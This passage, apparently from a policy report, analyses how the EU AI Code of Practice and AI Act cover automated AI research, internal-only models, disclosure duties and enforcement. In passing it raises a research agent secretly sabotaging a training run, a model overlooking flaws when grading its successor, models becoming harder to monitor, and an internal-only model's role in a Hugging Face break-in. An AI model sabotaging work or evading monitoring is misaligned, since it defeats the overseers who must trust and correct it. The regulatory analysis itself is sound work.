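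A conscientious provider could easily identify accelerated research as a risk this way. The Code lists automating AI R&D as a source of risk, and it lists materialising fast enough to outpace mitigations as a characteristic a risk can have. Signatories must also consider information that isn't specific to their model, which can include forecasts of algorithmic efficiency. The recitals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, add that signatories should extrapolate from current research and development trends when they identify risks.

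A provider that would rather not find this risk has some good arguments too. The final Code treats spread along the value chain as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk, restoring a condition that the drafters left out in December. The provider could argue that speed doesn't spread this way. The best reply is that the capabilities of the resulting models do spread once the provider sells them, but the provider can then say that it will assess those models when they exist.

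More importantly, the provider initially decides whether accelerated research belongs on the list, and it has a strong commercial interest in the answer. It has no such choice about the four specified risks. The AI Office can influence the provider's decision, because signatories have to take into account relevant information that the Office or the Act's scientific panel communicates. A public warning about automated AI R&D would therefore be hard for them to ignore. It is less clear that the Office would notice the problem in time. When the Code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to scan the frontier of AI development, and they asked for a foresight unit.

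Appendix 1.1 also mentions "concentration of power" among the examples that signatories will draw on when they compile their list of risks. The third draft's list of optional risks didn't include it. Concentration of power is probably the best basis in the text for covering accelerated research that remains under human control, since the danger there is that a few people control very capable models. A company far ahead in AI research could gain a great deal of power over its competitors, and perhaps over governments.

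However, it covers only part of the problem. If five companies sped up equally, power might be no more concentrated than before, but the defenders in the example would fall behind even faster. A provider would also have to describe its own success as a danger to society, which few companies are likely to do unprompted.

Accelerated research under human control is therefore still within the Code's scope, but providers have to identify it as a risk themselves. The drafters were right to call automated AI R&D a source of risk, but they could also have kept the concern about pace. Using wording from the third draft, they could have made the emergence of dangerous models "without adequate risk mitigations" a specified risk, whether or not anyone had lost control.

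## What the final Code requires, and its use since August 2025

A provider that does not list accelerated research as a risk must still assess loss of control and tell the AI Office about some of the ways its models help build other models. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

### Tiers and forecasts

Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* requires signatories to set risk tiers for loss of control. They must define the tiers mainly by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. None of the tiers has to concern AI research.

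A provider that chooses a tier for AI research must define at least one level its models have not yet reached. Once its models write most of its code, for example, the provider must describe a higher level and find a way to test for it. It must also leave a safety margin for later improvements in the model, for tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, and for safeguards that might fail.

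Capability tiers suit the pace of research less well, because pace depends on a company's computers and staff as well as its models. Under Measure 4.1, a provider that identifies accelerated research as a separate risk can use another criterion if tiers are unsuitable. A minimum interval between major models might qualify. Tiers remain compulsory for loss of control.

Measure 1.1 also requires a company to estimate in its Safety and Security Framework, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions. OpenAI has published a forecast of roughly this kind. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes OpenAI's goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher"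 by March 2028.

Automated research makes these forecasts harder, because it changes the speed at which the company approaches the next tier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next tier is 12 months away at today's pace, but the pace doubles every six months. The company then arrives after *T* months, where

$$\int_0^T 2^{t/6}\,dt = 12 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = 6\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{12\ln 2}{6}\right)\approx 7.5$$

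A tier that looks 24 months away would arrive in about 11.5 months, so a forecast that ignored the speed-up would be off by more than a year. The AI Office can at least see which pace the company assumed.

### What the AI Office learns about research inside a company

Most of the Office's information about the research itself comes from the Model Report, which covers the risks and mitigations of one model. Measure 7.1 requires the company to describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. If a model writes training code for its successor, or grades the successor's answers in safety tests, the company has to disclose this in the report. Grading matters as much as coding because a flawed model could overlook the same flaws in its successor.

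Measure 7.3 requires a high-level account of how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with other AI models. The Code's glossary uses "AI model" for any model and reserves "model" alone for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The company therefore has to mention any AI model it plans to use in this work, including a small in-house research model or one it never intends to sell.

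Under Measure 7.5, the report must also contain the information the Office needs to understand material changes in the risk landscape. The Code's examples are scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models, much more efficient architectures, better methods of distributed training, and reasoning traces that are harder for people to read. These are all results that research could produce, and none concerns the pace of research itself. But they are only examples, and a company whose agents had tripled its pace of research would struggle to argue that nothing material had changed.

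The report's timing is a bigger problem than its content. A signatory must submit the report when it puts a model on the market, but it may submit the full version up to 15 business days later if the Office has an interim report and considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. If a company today used a new model for research for that long before releasing it, the model's successor might be well under way by the time the Office read the report.

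The Office has a few earlier sources of information. The previous model's report should describe the company's plans for the next six months, and the Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold. The Code also requires lighter evaluations before release, at "trigger points" chosen by the company, such as a certain amount of training compute or a change in who has access. The day the model starts work as a research agent would be a sensible trigger, but the Code doesn't require it.

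Two other provisions are relevant to automated research without mentioning it. The first, on security, requires signatories to protect their models against insider threats, and the glossary counts AI models among the possible insiders. This is a practical safeguard because research agents need access to a laboratory's code and computers. However, it deals with theft and unauthorised access, and would do little about an agent that secretly sabotaged a training run it was assigned to.

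The other provision, Measure 8.1, concerns who is responsible for the risks. A company can satisfy it by making its head of research responsible for managing them and another executive responsible for monitoring them. This separation is useful for automated research because the head of research has the most to gain from letting the agents work faster. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for the measure.

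### Models that never leave the company

Lawyers disagree about whether any of these requirements apply to a model that a company uses but never sells. The Code seems to cover such models, because it defines "use" to include use by the signatory, and Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed with a model's development, sale or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. The second draft had a separate measure on internal deployment, Measure 6.3, while the final Code relies on this broad definition. But the Code exists to show compliance with the Act, so it can't extend the Act to models that the Act leaves out.

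The Act arguably has a gap for models that a company keeps to itself. It applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and a company that only uses its model internally has not done that. The Act also covers "putting into service", which can include a company's own use, but it applies that phrase to AI systems, not models.

Pistillo answers that a model can hardly do research without becoming part of a system. It needs tools, permissions and computing power, and the EU AI Act calls a model combined with these an AI system. Under Recital 97 of the Act, a model counts as being on the market when its provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service. Pistillo's example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models and used to improve its data centres, chip design and the training of those models.

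Recital 97 makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) interprets this to mean that the exception doesn't cover such models.

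The European Commission's later *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines says that internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for third parties, or affects the rights of people in the Union. It doesn't repeat the point about systemic risk. Using a research model to build the company's next commercial model would arguably still count as essential to a product, since the product wouldn't exist in the same form without it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

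Pistillo's argument has two weaknesses. It depends heavily on a non-binding recital, and a laboratory in California could reply that it hasn't put its research agents into service in the EU.

A company might also claim the Act's exception for scientific research. To define "scientific", Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals law, REACH, which distinguishes scientific research (done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year) from product-oriented research, such as scaling up a factory process. Using a thousand agents to improve a commercial model seems closer to product-oriented research. EU data protection law supports the opposite conclusion, because one of its recitals defines scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded technological development. REACH is probably the better guide, since Recital 25 of the AI Act also treats product-oriented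 research separately.

A model with no customers helped to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report: an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". It is hard to see why lawmakers would have wanted rules that covered a chatbot but not that model, though the incident doesn't settle what the Act means.

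### Who signed, and the companies' own thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to this report. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had thresholds for AI research, and they kept them when they revised their policies in 2025. Pistillo quotes the new wording:

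| Company | AI research capability in its 2025 policy |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher; causing "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling |
| OpenAI | Accelerating AI research, including by increasing the system's own capability |
| Google DeepMind | Accelerating AI progress substantially beyond historical rates; fully automating any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |

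Anthropic's wording barely changed from 2024, but Google DeepMind dropped the requirement that automation at its upper level come at a fraction of the cost of human labour. A model can now reach that level even if it is not much cheaper than human labour.

Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.5 against the first of its thresholds in late 2025 and concluded that the model could not fully automate the entry-level job. It added that models with highly effective scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) might plausibly be "not very far away" from doing so. This result fits awkwardly with a rule that calls for measurable tiers, because whether a model could replace a junior colleague is partly a judgement about the job, and Anthropic both designs the job and makes the judgement.

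### How well anyone can measure the capability

Tests based on task length leave less room for judgement. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then work out how long a task can take them before a model fails at it more than half the time. Pistillo quotes Kwa and colleagues, who found in 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 on their tasks.

A provider could base its tiers on this metric and use the trend for the forecast that Measure 1.1 requires. Going from tasks that take a person an eight-hour day to tasks that take a 40-hour week is a fivefold increase, or about 2.3 doublings, which would take about 16 months at that rate. Longer forecasts are much less precise. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% confidence interval of late 2028 to early 2031 for when a model will be able to complete month-long software tasks.

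Completing a month-long programming task also doesn't show that a model can do a month of research. Software tasks often have a clear test of success, and a model could complete very long ones and still be poor at choosing which experiment to run or noticing that a promising result is a fluke. To test for those abilities, a provider would probably need people to judge the work, which raises the same problem as Anthropic's threshold.

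These tests also leave out much of the risk described in the first draft. A model with no original ideas could still greatly speed up a laboratory by running its experiments, because so much of the work is engineering. A company could learn more about the effect on its pace by timing its own projects with and without the models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Under the Commission's rules for evaluations, it can ask for internal access to a model, its source code and its weights. Providers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models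 that were on the market before August 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). This delay has little effect on automated research, which mostly uses newer models.

The Office has started cautiously. It told companies that it would rely first on "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fell short, as CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* explains. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

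In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These were requests for information, and no fine or order to withdraw a model had been reported by early December. The Code's text appears unchanged since July 2025.

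On 16 November, the Office presented a review of technological developments to the Act's Advisory Forum, and Uuk lists AI R&D automation among the subjects. This is some progress, because when the Code came out, its drafters complained that no one at the Office was responsible for monitoring frontier AI. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

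With so few staff, the Office depends on what companies choose to measure. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. This is somewhat too strong for signatories, because Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the Office on request. But the Office has to know what to ask for, and a company with no tier for AI research may have no such decision on file.

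Some proposals would give the Office more information. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about compute use and evaluation results. Compute records would be especially useful for checking a company's description of its research agents, because running thousands of them requires a great many chips.

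### Amodei's proposal for a compulsory wait

Under the Code, a company that finds the risks acceptable can use a new model to help build its successor the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, along with compulsory risk assessments and outside testing. The waiting period would regulate automated research directly, whether or not the company had found a risk.

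A fixed wait causes the largest proportional delay when research is fastest. Suppose a developer builds four models in eight, four, two and one months, 15 months in total. If it waits 2.5 months before using each new model to build the next, the total rises to 22.5 months. The second model takes 6.5 months instead of four, a modest increase, while the last takes 3.5 months instead of one.

The 90-day wait addresses the worry about pace that the Code's drafters dropped, and it would apply even where managers had full control of their models. It might still be too short, because a company could produce about four much stronger models a year, and network defenders who needed nine months to adapt to each would fall behind. Someone would also have to define "much stronger", which raises the measurement problem again, and a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small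 steps.

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The charge is more plausible for compulsory testing, which smaller rivals would find harder to afford, than for a wait, which would mostly slow the leading companies.

The Commission could perhaps impose something similar on a single provider, because Article 93 of the Act allows it to request measures that reduce a systemic risk. It would need evidence that the provider's research posed such a risk. It would also first have to establish that the Act covers internal use if the provider had never sold the model.
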